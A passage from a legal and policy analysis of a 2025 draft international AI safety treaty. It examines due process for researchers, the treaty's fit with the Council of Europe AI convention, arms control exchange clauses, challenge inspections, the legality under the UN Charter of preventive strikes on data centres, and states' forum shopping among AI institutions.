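The 2025 draft would probably not qualify for this presumption. Only governments can raise a dispute under Article XI, and the Executive Council, which decides disputes, also appoints the head of the treaty body. The researcher has no right of appeal. The Netherlands would also choose its own penalties, so it would be fully responsible for them even if the presumption applied.

The UN Security Council listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of terrorism, and the European Community froze his assets. He never learned what the evidence was and could not challenge it. In *Kadi* (2008), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the European measure as it applied to him, though it gave the authorities up to three months to correct the faults. The UN Charter takes priority over other treaties, but that did not stop the court from reviewing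 European law. An ordinary AI treaty would lack that priority, so an EU regulation carrying it out would be even less likely to escape review.

The UN responded to such criticism in 2009 by creating an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list. In a second *Kadi* judgment in 2013, the court still insisted on judicial review. It accepted that a government might withhold secret evidence from the person concerned, but the judges had to be able to examine it.

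*Al-Dulimi v. Switzerland* (2016) concerned an Iraqi who was said to have managed money for Saddam Hussein's intelligence services. The UN Security Council had put him on a sanctions list, and Switzerland moved to confiscate his assets. Swiss courts confirmed that he was on the list but refused to review whether the listing was justified. The European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had violated his right to a fair hearing. Since the Council's resolution did not clearly exclude judicial review, Switzerland should have read it as allowing its courts to check that the listing was not arbitrary. The 2025 draft does not exclude review either, so a Dutch court could read it the same way and review the treaty body's decision about the training method.

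An AI treaty would have a much better chance of surviving these courts if it contained the following safeguards:

- The treaty body gives the researcher written reasons, leaving out only details that would be dangerous to reveal.
- An independent tribunal, with technical advisers and judges cleared to see secrets, can overturn the classification.
- The tribunal makes a first decision before an emergency classification reaches the end of its thirty days.
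- Every ban expires unless the treaty body renews it with fresh reasons.
- National courts may refuse to enforce a decision that is arbitrary.

The United States and China might resist a tribunal that could overrule them, though a tribunal for individual researchers would not need any power over chip limits or inspections. A tribunal could also increase the risk of leaks, because more people would see dangerous methods. An advisory office like the UN ombudsperson would be easier to negotiate, but the second *Kadi* judgment suggests that it would not satisfy European courts.

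### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe (2026) describes its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first legally binding treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is the 46-member organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights and is separate from the EU.

Parties to the AI convention must protect privacy, equality and human dignity when public authorities use AI, or when companies use it on their behalf. They must also provide oversight, continuing risk assessment, and remedies for people whose rights are violated through the use of AI. For other companies, each party may apply the convention's rules directly or deal with the risks in another suitable way. Norway has chosen to apply the rules directly, and the EU will rely mainly on its AI Act.

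The Council of Europe's AI convention is not yet in force. The Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government record, lists 21 signatories: the EU and 20 states, including Canada, Israel, Japan, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States. China has not signed. Only the EU has ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and then a wait of at least three months. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards the three. If enough states ratified in December 2026, the convention would take effect in April 2027 at the earliest.

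Some of its rules would support an AI safety treaty. Parties must consider whether they need a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that they judge incompatible with human rights, and must cooperate to prevent risks. A government that wanted to restrict dangerous systems could present the safety treaty as a continuation of these commitments.

Other rules in the convention would be in tension with the 2025 draft. If a government used AI to search researchers' messages for signs of prohibited work, its rules on privacy, oversight and remedies could apply. The convention also encourages controlled environments in which developers can test new systems, but a strict research ban might leave developers with little to test there.

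The exemptions make such clashes less likely. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international human rights law. It also mostly excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The scientist's unpublished method would normally fall outside it, as would most of the training runs that Article IV of the draft limits. The convention has no rules on chips or the scale of training.

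The convention's clause on other treaties covers only agreements that parties already have on the same matters, which they may keep applying if they do so consistently with the convention's purpose. A later AI safety treaty would so fall under the ordinary rules on successive treaties. The convention also preserves people's rights under other agreements, so a government could not use it to weaken the scientist's claim under the ICCPR or the European Convention.

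## Would an AI treaty contradict arms control agreements and the law on force?

The Council of Europe's convention leaves national defence to other law, including arms control treaties. Nearly every state has joined all three main treaties on weapons of mass destruction, which cover nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Each treaty restricts weapons but also promises its members access to the peaceful uses of the same science. An AI treaty that withheld chips and models from states outside it could break those promises.

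### Promises of peaceful exchange

Suppose a vaccine institute in state C orders H100s from a company in A to run models that design proteins. C has not joined the AI treaty, but A and C both belong to the three weapons treaties.

| Clause | What members promise | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), Article IV | An "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for it | The treaty's bans on spreading and acquiring nuclear weapons |
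| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Article X | The same exchange for peaceful uses of biological agents and toxins | A ban on helping anyone to make biological weapons |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Article XI | The same exchange in chemistry, and no trade restrictions between members that are incompatible with the convention | A ban on helping anyone to make chemical weapons |

The General Assembly's 2024 resolution on peaceful uses borrows some of this language, but the resolution is not binding and the treaties are.

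C's claim depends partly on what the institute wants to buy. A fermenter is plainly equipment for using biological agents. An H100 chip can also run a chatbot, so A would deny that Article X covers it. A would find it harder to justify withholding a trained protein-design model, which is close to the "scientific and technological information" that the article mentions.

None of the clauses requires a government to approve a particular sale. Members promise to "facilitate" the "fullest possible" exchange, and they can argue about what is possible. A could offer the institute computing time in a supervised data centre, which the 2025 draft agreement allows.

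The Chemical Weapons Convention would cause A more difficulty, because its ban on incompatible trade restrictions extends to "those in any international agreements", which would include an AI treaty. A chip embargo could slow a drug company's chemistry work in C. C would still have to show that the embargo was incompatible with the convention, for instance because it defeated the convention's promise of exchange.

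The three treaties also give little support to A's reason for refusing. The Biological Weapons Convention lets A withhold a model that would help someone make a virus deadlier, and may require it to. But it has no exception for the fear that C will build superintelligence. A blanket refusal to supply AI tools for these sciences would therefore be hard to defend. A ban with a working exception for supervised research probably would not breach any of the treaties.

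The 2025 draft has only part of such an exception. Its allowances for scientific and medical AI cover work inside member states, but Article VI's presumption against selling chips to C still applies. Negotiators could add a presumption of approval for named scientific projects that accept inspectors.

They could also require the treaty body to promote research, access and benefit-sharing as well as monitor compliance, as Belfield proposes for an international AI agency. The nuclear and chemical weapons agencies already do both. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which presents case studies of five security arrangements, found that the agencies' support for peaceful uses gave states a reason to take part.

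No international court has ruled on how much exchange these clauses require. The nuclear and biological treaties have no court of their own, and under the Chemical Weapons Convention, disputes go to the International Court of Justice only if both sides agree. C would have a plausible argument but could probably raise it only at a review conference.

### The quarrel over export control clubs

Governments have argued about the same promises for decades, because suppliers of dangerous technology coordinate their export controls in informal groups. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Since 1992, its members have generally required buyers that are not recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept international inspection of all their nuclear activities.

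Many developing countries object that the Nuclear Suppliers Group added conditions to a bargain that all parties had already made in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The suppliers answer that Article IV of the treaty gives no state a right to a particular technology, and that nobody would trade in reactors without confidence about how buyers would use them. The suppliers weakened their case in 2008, when they exempted India from the inspection condition even though India had never joined the treaty. An AI coalition that made exceptions for friendly outsiders would cause the same resentment.

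The Australia Group does similar work for chemical and biological exports. It formed in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. In 1992, to help complete the Chemical Weapons Convention, its members promised to review their controls, aiming to remove them for countries that complied fully. The members still have controls, which Iran and others have opposed by citing Article XI of the convention.

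The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, including some electronics. It replaced CoCom, the Cold War system of Western controls on exports to communist countries, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for the chip embargo they propose. No treaty promises general access to the goods on Wassenaar's lists, so complaints about it are mostly political rather than legal. Its members decide by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues note accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the lists.

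The clubs' guidelines are not binding, so a supplier that thinks Article IV requires an export can approve it. Article VI of the 2025 draft would let the supplier do so only if the treaty body agreed.

C would also have fewer alternative suppliers than a country refused nuclear equipment. According to Belfield, each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Having so few suppliers makes an embargo easier to enforce, but the promise of exchange is worth much less to C once those suppliers have joined the AI treaty.

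### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection lets members check a site at short notice when they suspect cheating. Scher and colleagues modelled their version on the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but changed who controls the inspections and how much inspectors can do.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | 2025 draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting an inspection | Any member can demand one; three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council can stop it within 12 hours | Any member can ask for one; the United States and China must both agree |
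| Access to the site | At most 108 hours after the inspectors enter the country | Within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call |
| People and vehicles leaving | Inspectors may check departing vehicles, but not people or their private cars | Officials may inspect any person or vehicle |
| Number of inspections | No annual limit, but the Council can stop abusive requests | 20 a year in each member's territory |

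The draft's inspections would therefore be harder to start and more intrusive once they began. Either leading power could block an inspection of its own data centres, while a small member could not block any inspection but would have a say in choosing the inspectors.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host government can protect secrets through managed access. It may remove confidential papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking for banned substances. It may also ask inspectors to choose a set number of rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden item is unrelated to the suspected violation.

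This works fairly well for chemistry because inspectors can detect a nerve agent in a sample without learning how a company makes its medicines. It would work badly in a data centre, where the computers are the evidence. If the chips were covered and switched off, inspectors could count them but couldn't tell what they had been running the day before.

Nuclear verification offers a better model. From 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on instruments with an "information barrier", which could measure secret weapons material and display only whether it met agreed criteria. An AI version might analyse a cluster's records and report only whether the cluster had exceeded the training limit, though inspectors would need to be confident that nobody had altered the records or the software.

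Such a barrier might be legally required at some sites. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, for example, uses a supercomputer to simulate nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the United States from helping states without nuclear weapons to make them, so the United States could not give an inspector from such a state free access to the simulation code. The lighter checks that Article VII of the 2025 draft allows at sensitive facilities should let the United States comply with both treaties.

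The chemical weapons agency also has stricter confidentiality rules than the draft. Its staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave, and a commission can hear disputes about leaks. The draft limits challenge inspectors to reporting relevant information, but it also requires the treaty body to share everything with the United States and China. Negotiators could at least let the limit on inspectors override the duty to share.

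According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected a proposed way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. The convention still has no formal inspections, and it was defectors who exposed the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme. Companies guard their AI models at least as closely as that proprietary information, so governments would probably accept intrusive checks only if they thought the danger was very high.

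In the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 28 years, from 1997 to 2025, its members never used a challenge inspection. A member that requests one may have to reveal intelligence sources, might turn out to be wrong and can expect an accusation in return. Members have instead relied on routine inspections, consultations and, in Syria, special fact-finding missions. The threat of a challenge may have deterred some cheating, but the absence of challenge inspections doesn't show how much.

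Demanding access can also end a state's cooperation. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency asked for a special inspection of two sites in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A right to 20 challenge inspections a year will reassure nobody if governments are afraid to use it, so AI negotiators should put most of their effort into the continuous monitoring in Article VII.

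### Striking a data centre in a country outside the treaty

Suppose C has never joined the treaty, so routine monitoring is impossible, and satellites detect a large new data centre there. Under Article XII of the 2025 draft, A may sabotage the data centre, seize its chips or bomb it if there is credible evidence that C is trying to build superintelligence.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force against another state. The main exceptions are force that the Security Council authorises and self-defence under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". The target state can also consent, but C has not.

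Some lawyers read Article 51 literally and allow self-defence only once an attack has begun. Others, along with the American and British governments, also allow it against an imminent attack. They often cite a test that the American statesman Daniel Webster developed after British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in 1837. The need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Far fewer lawyers accept force against a danger that might appear later.

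Under Article XII, a member may act if another state "imminently intends to conduct activities aimed at developing or deploying ASI". Only those activities need to be imminent, so the article could cover C even if C were years from success and had no wish to harm anyone. Under the ordinary law of self-defence, A would need evidence that an armed attack was imminent, and training a model is not an armed attack.

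The draft's definitions make the problem worse. Under Article II, anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A training run of 2 × 10^22 operations needs approval and would take sixteen H100s about two weeks. If a company in C did this without permission, A could presume it was trying to build superintelligence, even though C never accepted the limit. Article XII still requires any action to be necessary and proportionate, which should rule out bombing a rack of sixteen chips.

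Scher and colleagues justify the article by the "scale and speed" of the threat. If superintelligence could kill everyone soon after somebody built it, a government that waited for an attack would have no chance to defend itself. They also think that stating the consequences openly would strengthen deterrence and allow the treaty to limit the use of force. Force would be a last resort. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, could not seek to annex territory or change the target's government, and would face review by the Executive Council.

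The argument about timing has some legal support. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former British government lawyer, proposed judging imminence partly by the probable scale of an attack and by whether there would be another chance to prevent it. The British government adopted these factors in 2017. They would help A if C had decided to use an AI system as a weapon, but much less if the danger were an accident, because they concern an attack that somebody is expected to make.

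Scher and colleagues cite sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet cyberattack on its centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as evidence that governments can carry out such measures. These precedents do not show that the measures are legal. The Security Council ordered the sanctions, but it did not authorise Stuxnet or the 2025 strikes. In 1998 the United States and Britain argued that earlier Council resolutions about Iraq authorised the bombing, but Russia and China rejected that interpretation.

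A closer precedent counts against Article XII. In 1981 Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in Iraq, arguing that it had to act before Iraq could make nuclear weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter.

Opponents of preventive force worry most that other countries could use the same argument. A panel of senior officials that advised the UN Secretary-General in 2004 accepted self-defence against imminent attacks, but wanted governments to take more distant dangers to the Security Council. It warned, "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." If one country may bomb a data centre because of what another might build, the other could claim the same right against the 100,000-chip data centres in treaty countries.

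The international lawyer Marko Milanovic made a related objection to Israel's 2025 strikes on Iran. He argued that, even on a broad view of self-defence, Israel would have needed evidence that Iran had committed itself to attacking with a nuclear weapon once it had one. State A would find it even harder to produce such evidence against a government that believed its AI was safe.

The drafters' best reply is that these rules were developed for weapons, which somebody has to decide to use. A misaligned AI might attack without anyone making that decision, so a test based on hostile intent could fail to cover the worst case. That is a serious argument for changing the law or for Security Council action, but it is not good evidence that Article 51 already permits the strike.

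### Why the members' consent would not be enough

Members of the AI treaty could not make an unlawful attack on C lawful by agreeing to it among themselves. The ban on aggression is a peremptory norm, so an article that authorised aggression would void the whole treaty. Article XII commits the parties not to treat a qualifying Protective Action as aggression, but this binds only them, so C could still call the strike an armed attack and defend itself.

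C's allies could help defend it, and some of them might belong to the AI treaty. A mutual defence pact between B and C might require B to resist A's attack, while Article XII would forbid B to take reprisals for it. Reading the treaty to permit only strikes already lawful under the Charter would avoid this conflict, because no state may use self-defence against lawful self-defence, but Article XII would then add very little to the Charter.

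Strikes on members are a harder case, because a state can consent to foreign military action on its own territory. Some treaties appear to give this consent in advance. The African Union's founding treaty allows the Union to intervene in a member state in grave circumstances, such as genocide. Turkey relied on a 1960 treaty when it invaded Cyprus in 1974, and lawyers still dispute whether that treaty permitted force.

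Many lawyers doubt that a state's advance consent to force remains valid if its government objects when the force is used. A state that had withdrawn from the AI treaty would have an even stronger objection, but under Article XV it could still face Protective Actions. A government could reduce the uncertainty by consenting only to specific measures, such as remotely disabling chips, which would also cause far less harm than an air strike.

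Article XII may raise a problem even if nobody uses it, because Article 2(4) of the UN Charter also bans threats of force. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that a stated readiness to use force is unlawful if the force itself would be. A treaty containing a public threat to strike outsiders could therefore contradict the Charter from the day it takes effect.

Even if the decision to use force were lawful, the target would have to be lawful too. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilian objects, and a commercial data centre is normally one unless its use or purpose contributes effectively to military action. Under Article XII, members would minimise civilian harm "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which is weaker than the existing rule. Scher and colleagues suggest that another agreement might treat AI data centres as military facilities, but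 a treaty label could not make a data centre full of hospital records a lawful target. They also acknowledge that many data centres are near cities.

Negotiators could avoid most of these problems by replacing Article XII with a duty to take violations to the Security Council, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does in especially grave cases. They could add that nothing in the treaty changes the Charter's rules on force. Scher and colleagues accept that an agreement could leave the threat of force implicit. But these changes would weaken deterrence, especially if the state building the data centre had a veto or an ally with one.

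### Autonomous weapons and the military computing gap

Countries are negotiating separately over military AI under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The talks concern weapons that can select and attack targets without a person giving the final order to fire. In 2023 the parties asked a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That phrase left open whether the result would be binding.

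Work on an AI weapons treaty sped up in autumn 2026. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) describes a September document, accepted by all 128 parties, that could lead to global rules. In October a Peruvian diplomat, Elmer Schialer, proposed 30 days of negotiations over two years and a draft protocol by 2028. A week later 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

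The parties met in Geneva in November and agreed to begin drafting an instrument on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, according to a Swiss government announcement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). They did not agree to negotiate a binding ban, although the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

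CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel, among others. Switzerland called the decision a significant step forward, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

An agreement on these lines would be unlikely to conflict with an AI treaty, because it would regulate how armed forces use certain weapons, while the treaty would regulate how anyone trains large models. The convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, bans the use and transfer of such weapons but not research on them. An autonomous weapons protocol modelled on it would not restrict training.

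The greater danger is that neither agreement will cover military computing. A model that plans campaigns, analyses intelligence or recommends targets to a human commander is not an autonomous weapon, so the Geneva talks may never address it. If an AI treaty exempted the armed forces, no treaty would limit how a military trained that model. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, a military cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations, a hundred times the draft's ceiling, in about 12 days.

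The 2025 draft does not contain this exemption. Its training limits apply to governments as well as companies, and military data centres are still checked, though less strictly. But Scher and colleagues expect armed forces and intelligence agencies to resist any monitoring, and the two countries with the most to hide would lead the negotiations. An exemption would also tempt companies to move their largest training runs into defence contracts.

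Nuclear safeguards offer a model for a compromise. A state without nuclear weapons may take uranium out of routine inspection to fuel a submarine reactor, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty bans nuclear explosives but not every military use of nuclear energy. The state must first make an arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, tell it how much uranium it is taking out and promise not to use that uranium in weapons. Armed forces could likewise keep the content of their computing secret while declaring their chips, using an information barrier to prove how many training operations they ran in total, and obeying the same ceiling as everyone else.

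## Would states use the overlap to avoid their obligations?

Besides using a military exemption, a government can get around an AI treaty rule it dislikes by taking its complaint, or the whole subject, to an institution it expects to be more favorable. Many institutions already deal with AI.

### Four ways to use a second institution

The simplest tactic is forum shopping, in which a state chooses among existing tribunals or organisations. When the United States raised its tariffs on Mexican brooms in 1996, Mexico could have complained to the WTO, but it chose a NAFTA panel and won. The same year, the United States complained to the WTO about Canada's restrictions on American magazines. It also won, partly because NAFTA's exemption for cultural industries did not protect Canada at the WTO.

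In *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, Busch (2007) used these two disputes to argue that governments consider both where they are most likely to win and where the precedent will be useful later. A WTO ruling can affect a country's trade with every member, while a NAFTA ruling mattered to only three countries. A government that restricts imports itself may prefer a regional ruling, because trading partners outside the region cannot easily use it against that government. Some governments do not file at all because they prefer to set no precedent.

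In regime shifting, states move rule-making to another forum, not just a single dispute. In the 1980s American companies wanted stronger patent protection abroad, but the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) gave each country one vote, and developing countries wanted weaker standards. *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) describes how the United States and its allies took the subject to the trade talks that created the WTO. Developing countries thought those talks would deal mainly with counterfeit goods, but they had to accept the TRIPS agreement or lose the benefits of the tariff cuts.

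Morse and Keohane borrow the term "regime shifting" from the legal scholar Laurence Helfer. Developing countries and their allies soon used the tactic themselves, raising intellectual property in bodies dealing with biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights, where they had more support. Their efforts produced new treaties, as well as declarations that reinterpreted existing ones.

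States can create a rival institution if no existing one suits them. In 2002 a Spanish warship stopped the *So San*, a North Korean vessel carrying missiles, but had to release it because the law of the sea gave no ground for seizing the cargo. The following year the United States and ten partners founded the Proliferation Security Initiative, an informal group whose members help each other intercept such shipments. They also persuaded states that register many foreign ships to agree to boardings. By late 2012 the group had more than 100 participants, though China, Brazil, India and South Africa were not among them. A coalition worried about smuggled AI chips could form a similar group.

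States can also try to weaken an old rule by writing a new one that contradicts it. The WTO's agreement on food safety generally requires a scientific risk assessment before a country restricts imports. The Cartagena Protocol lets a country refuse a genetically modified organism while scientists are still unsure of the risk. Its supporters could not get that freedom by changing WTO law. Opponents of a chip embargo might similarly promote a treaty guaranteeing every country access to computing, then cite it against the embargo.

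### How often it happens, and to whom

Morse and Keohane describe when such challenges are likely. A group of states must first fail to change an institution from within, and the group must have an alternative outside it. If the group's threat to leave is believable and nobody can block reform, the institution usually gives way. A rival appears when the institution doubts the threat or when a powerful member vetoes the change. The World Health Organization misjudged such a threat in 1999 when it closed a vaccine programme, and the programme's supporters founded the vaccine alliance GAVI a year later. The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues risks prompting a rival because it gives the United States and China a veto over any reform.

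The largest quantitative test is indirect. *Institutional overlap and the survival of intergovernmental organisations* examines 534 organisations that existed between 1815 and 2016. It scores how closely each one's tasks and subjects resembled those of others and estimates its chance of survival, allowing for region, period and subject. The estimated chance is 57.5 percent for organisations with the lowest overlap at founding and 89.7 percent for those with the highest. The uncertainty is considerable, with ranges of about 41 to 74 percent and 81 to 99 percent.

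Overlap helped organisations survive only when they had members in common and many of the nine most powerful states (the G7, China and Russia) took part. The study concludes that powerful governments keep similar organisations alive so that they can choose between them. That explanation fits the pattern, but the data record only whether an organisation existed, not why governments kept it or whether any government chose between forums. It is safer to conclude that an AI treaty would have to coexist with its competitors for a long time.

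Overlap can strengthen rules as well as weaken them. *Value differentiation, policy change and cooperation in international regime complexes* (Pratt, 2023) combines a formal model with a comparison of election observation and forest carbon offsets. It finds that standards suffer when institutions are interchangeable but can rise when a stricter institution offers greater benefits.

For example, suppose AI rules run from 0 (none) to 1 (very strict), and a government would choose 0.3 on its own. A strict body requires 0.6 and offers benefits of 0.4. Subtracting the 0.3 the government has to move leaves a net gain of 0.1 from joining. A lax body that requires 0.35 and offers the same benefits gives a net gain of 0.35, so the government will choose it. But if the lax body can offer only 0.05, joining it brings no net gain, and the government will join the strict body instead.

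*The complex effects of regime complexity* (2025) argues that the effects of overlap depend on why governments or other actors turn it into an open conflict. For example, a government that challenges a chip ban because its hospitals need computers may settle for supervised access, but one that wants to build superintelligence probably will not.

### One dispute in several courts

Ireland's attempt to stop a British nuclear plant shows that parallel cases can go badly. The MOX plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea coast, recycled nuclear material. In 2001 Ireland began two arbitrations against the United Kingdom. One was about information that Britain had withheld, and was brought under OSPAR, a regional convention on the marine environment. The other was about pollution, and was brought under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

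Ireland lost the information case in 2003. NEI Magazine reported that the pollution tribunal suspended its proceedings the same year because it wanted a clearer understanding of how EU membership affected the two countries' rights. The European Commission then took Ireland to court, arguing that only the EU's own court could rule on a dispute about Community law, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law. In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (2006), reprinted by Times Higher Education, the European Court of Justice agreed and ordered Ireland to pay the costs. Ireland later withdrew its claim, so no tribunal decided whether the plant was polluting the sea unlawfully.

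The same thing could happen under an AI treaty that the EU had joined. If France suspected Germany of hiding a data centre and complained to the treaty's Executive Council, the Commission might sue France for taking the complaint to the wrong body.

In the Swordfish dispute, each side went to a different court, under the body of law that suited it. Chile had closed its ports to European ships that caught swordfish in the south-east Pacific. In 2000 the European Community complained to the WTO that Chile was obstructing trade. Chile took the Community to the law of the sea tribunal, arguing that the Community had failed to conserve the fish. They suspended both cases in 2001 while they negotiated, and eventually settled without a ruling in either case.

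In the Swordfish case, the threat of contradictory judgments may have encouraged a settlement, which is reassuring. But the dispute took most of a decade to close, and chips become outdated much sooner than that.

### Why an AI treaty may be different

Most of this evidence comes from trade, health and the environment, where a treaty can lose a few members and still work. The 2025 draft depends on the United States and China. If China left, the treaty body might keep its offices and staff, and a study of which treaty bodies survive would count it as still operating, but the limit on training would have failed.

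The case studies also cannot show how often dissatisfaction leads to evasion. Morse and Keohane chose cases in which a challenge took place, so their sample omits states that disliked a rule but obeyed it. They describe their work as a way of classifying challenges, not explaining them.

Great powers can also simply leave a treaty, without looking for a friendlier tribunal. In 2019 the United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a 1987 agreement with Moscow, citing Russian violations and China's freedom to build the same missiles. There are too few comparable treaties to estimate statistically how likely the United States or China would be to leave an AI treaty. For those two, secret cheating and withdrawal are probably greater dangers than forum shopping, though a favourable ruling elsewhere could give either of them an excuse.

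### Who prefers which AI forum

Governments already disagree about where to discuss AI.

| Forum | Who takes part | What it can do | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 independent experts on the panel; all UN members in the Dialogue | Assess evidence and hold discussions | China and many developing countries, because every state has a voice |
| AI summits: Bletchley (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025), New Delhi (2026) | Invited governments, companies and researchers | Issue declarations and collect voluntary promises | Host countries, which gain influence over the agenda |
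| G7 and OECD | Mostly wealthy democracies | Write principles and codes, and collect companies' reports | Japan, European countries and other allies with similar laws |
| World AI cooperation organisation, proposed by China | Open to any state | Promote development and shared access | China, and states that want technology without Western conditions |
| UN Security Council | Fifteen states, five with vetoes | Bind every UN member | The five permanent members, as long as they can block action against themselves |
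| US–China talks | Two governments | Exchange warnings and perhaps agree limits | Both, because no third country can obstruct them |

The United States has been wary of the UN bodies. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action* contrasts the American preference for private enterprise and alliances among democracies with China's use of multilateral forums. The United States is by far the largest member in a group of allies, but it has only one of the 193 votes in the General Assembly.

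China's preference also serves its interests. Just Security links China's image as a champion of multilateral cooperation to its opposition to American export controls. Gizmodo's *The U.S. May Change Strategy in Its Battle With China for AI* reports that Premier Li Qiang proposed the new cooperation organisation at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and that the organisation might have its headquarters there. A year later, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reported that the United States and China were moving further apart.

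Yet both governments turned to direct talks about the most serious dangers. President Trump visited China in May 2026, and Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits that meeting with a more pragmatic approach to AI. During President Xi's three-day visit to Washington in September, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*) and to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

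The Trump-Xi summit produced no limit on AI training and no rule on chips. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who said both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for global competition, which makes strong joint action difficult. Two days before the summit's main announcements, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council on AI risks. The Council could have bound every country, but the two leading powers made their practical arrangements with each other.

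The bilateral channel is modest, but it includes the two states whose participation matters most for a training limit. The General Assembly can pass a resolution with more than a hundred votes without changing what either state builds. If the talks did grow into a treaty, other countries would face rules they had no part in writing and would have good reason to look for another forum.

### A state that cannot buy chips

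Suppose the United States, China and their partners adopt the 2025 draft, and state A, a party to the treaty, refuses to sell chips to state C, which has not joined. C can respond in four places.

C would have a strong claim at the WTO unless an exception applied, but it could wait years for a ruling. China complained about the American steel tariffs in 2018 and got a panel ruling in December 2022. Even if C won, it would probably get no chips. Winning would also be risky on Busch's argument, because other members could later cite the ruling against C's own export restrictions.

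C could get the chips through the treaty body. A can ask the body to authorise the sale, or C can negotiate to join and accept inspections and training limits in return for chips. C's bargaining position is strongest before it signs, particularly if it negotiates alongside other states the coalition wants as members.

C could probably find a majority in the UN General Assembly to condemn the embargo. It could also ask the Assembly to seek an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice. The Court's climate opinion took 28 months, from the Assembly's request in March 2023 to its delivery in July 2025. An opinion in C's favour would embarrass the treaty's members and help C in negotiations, but it would not oblige anyone to supply C with chips.

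Staying outside does C no harm at first, because it can keep training large models on the chips it has and may be able to rent others abroad. But its chips will age, and it would remain a possible target of Protective Actions. C's prospects depend mostly on which other states stay outside. If China had refused to join, C could buy Chinese chips and ignore the embargo, but with both leading powers in the treaty, it has no comparable supplier.

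C would probably file a WTO complaint, support a critical resolution and negotiate membership at the same time, much as Chile and the European Community litigated while seeking a settlement. For a state in C's position, the overlap is more useful for getting better terms than for escaping the treaty altogether.

A member that regretted the embargo could use the same institutions more quietly. A might encourage C to sue, defend the case badly and then tell B that WTO law required the sale. This would not legally release A from its promise to B, but it would give A's government a political excuse. The AI treaty could require members to defend such cases seriously and let other members see the arguments in advance.

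### When a second forum does some good

Weak states sometimes need another forum because the first one ignores them. After TRIPS, developing countries and health campaigners took their case for cheaper AIDS medicines to the World Health Organization and UN human rights bodies. In 2001 the WTO's members declared that TRIPS should not prevent governments from protecting public health. Vanuatu, a country of about 300,000 people, led the campaign that took climate change to the International Court of Justice.

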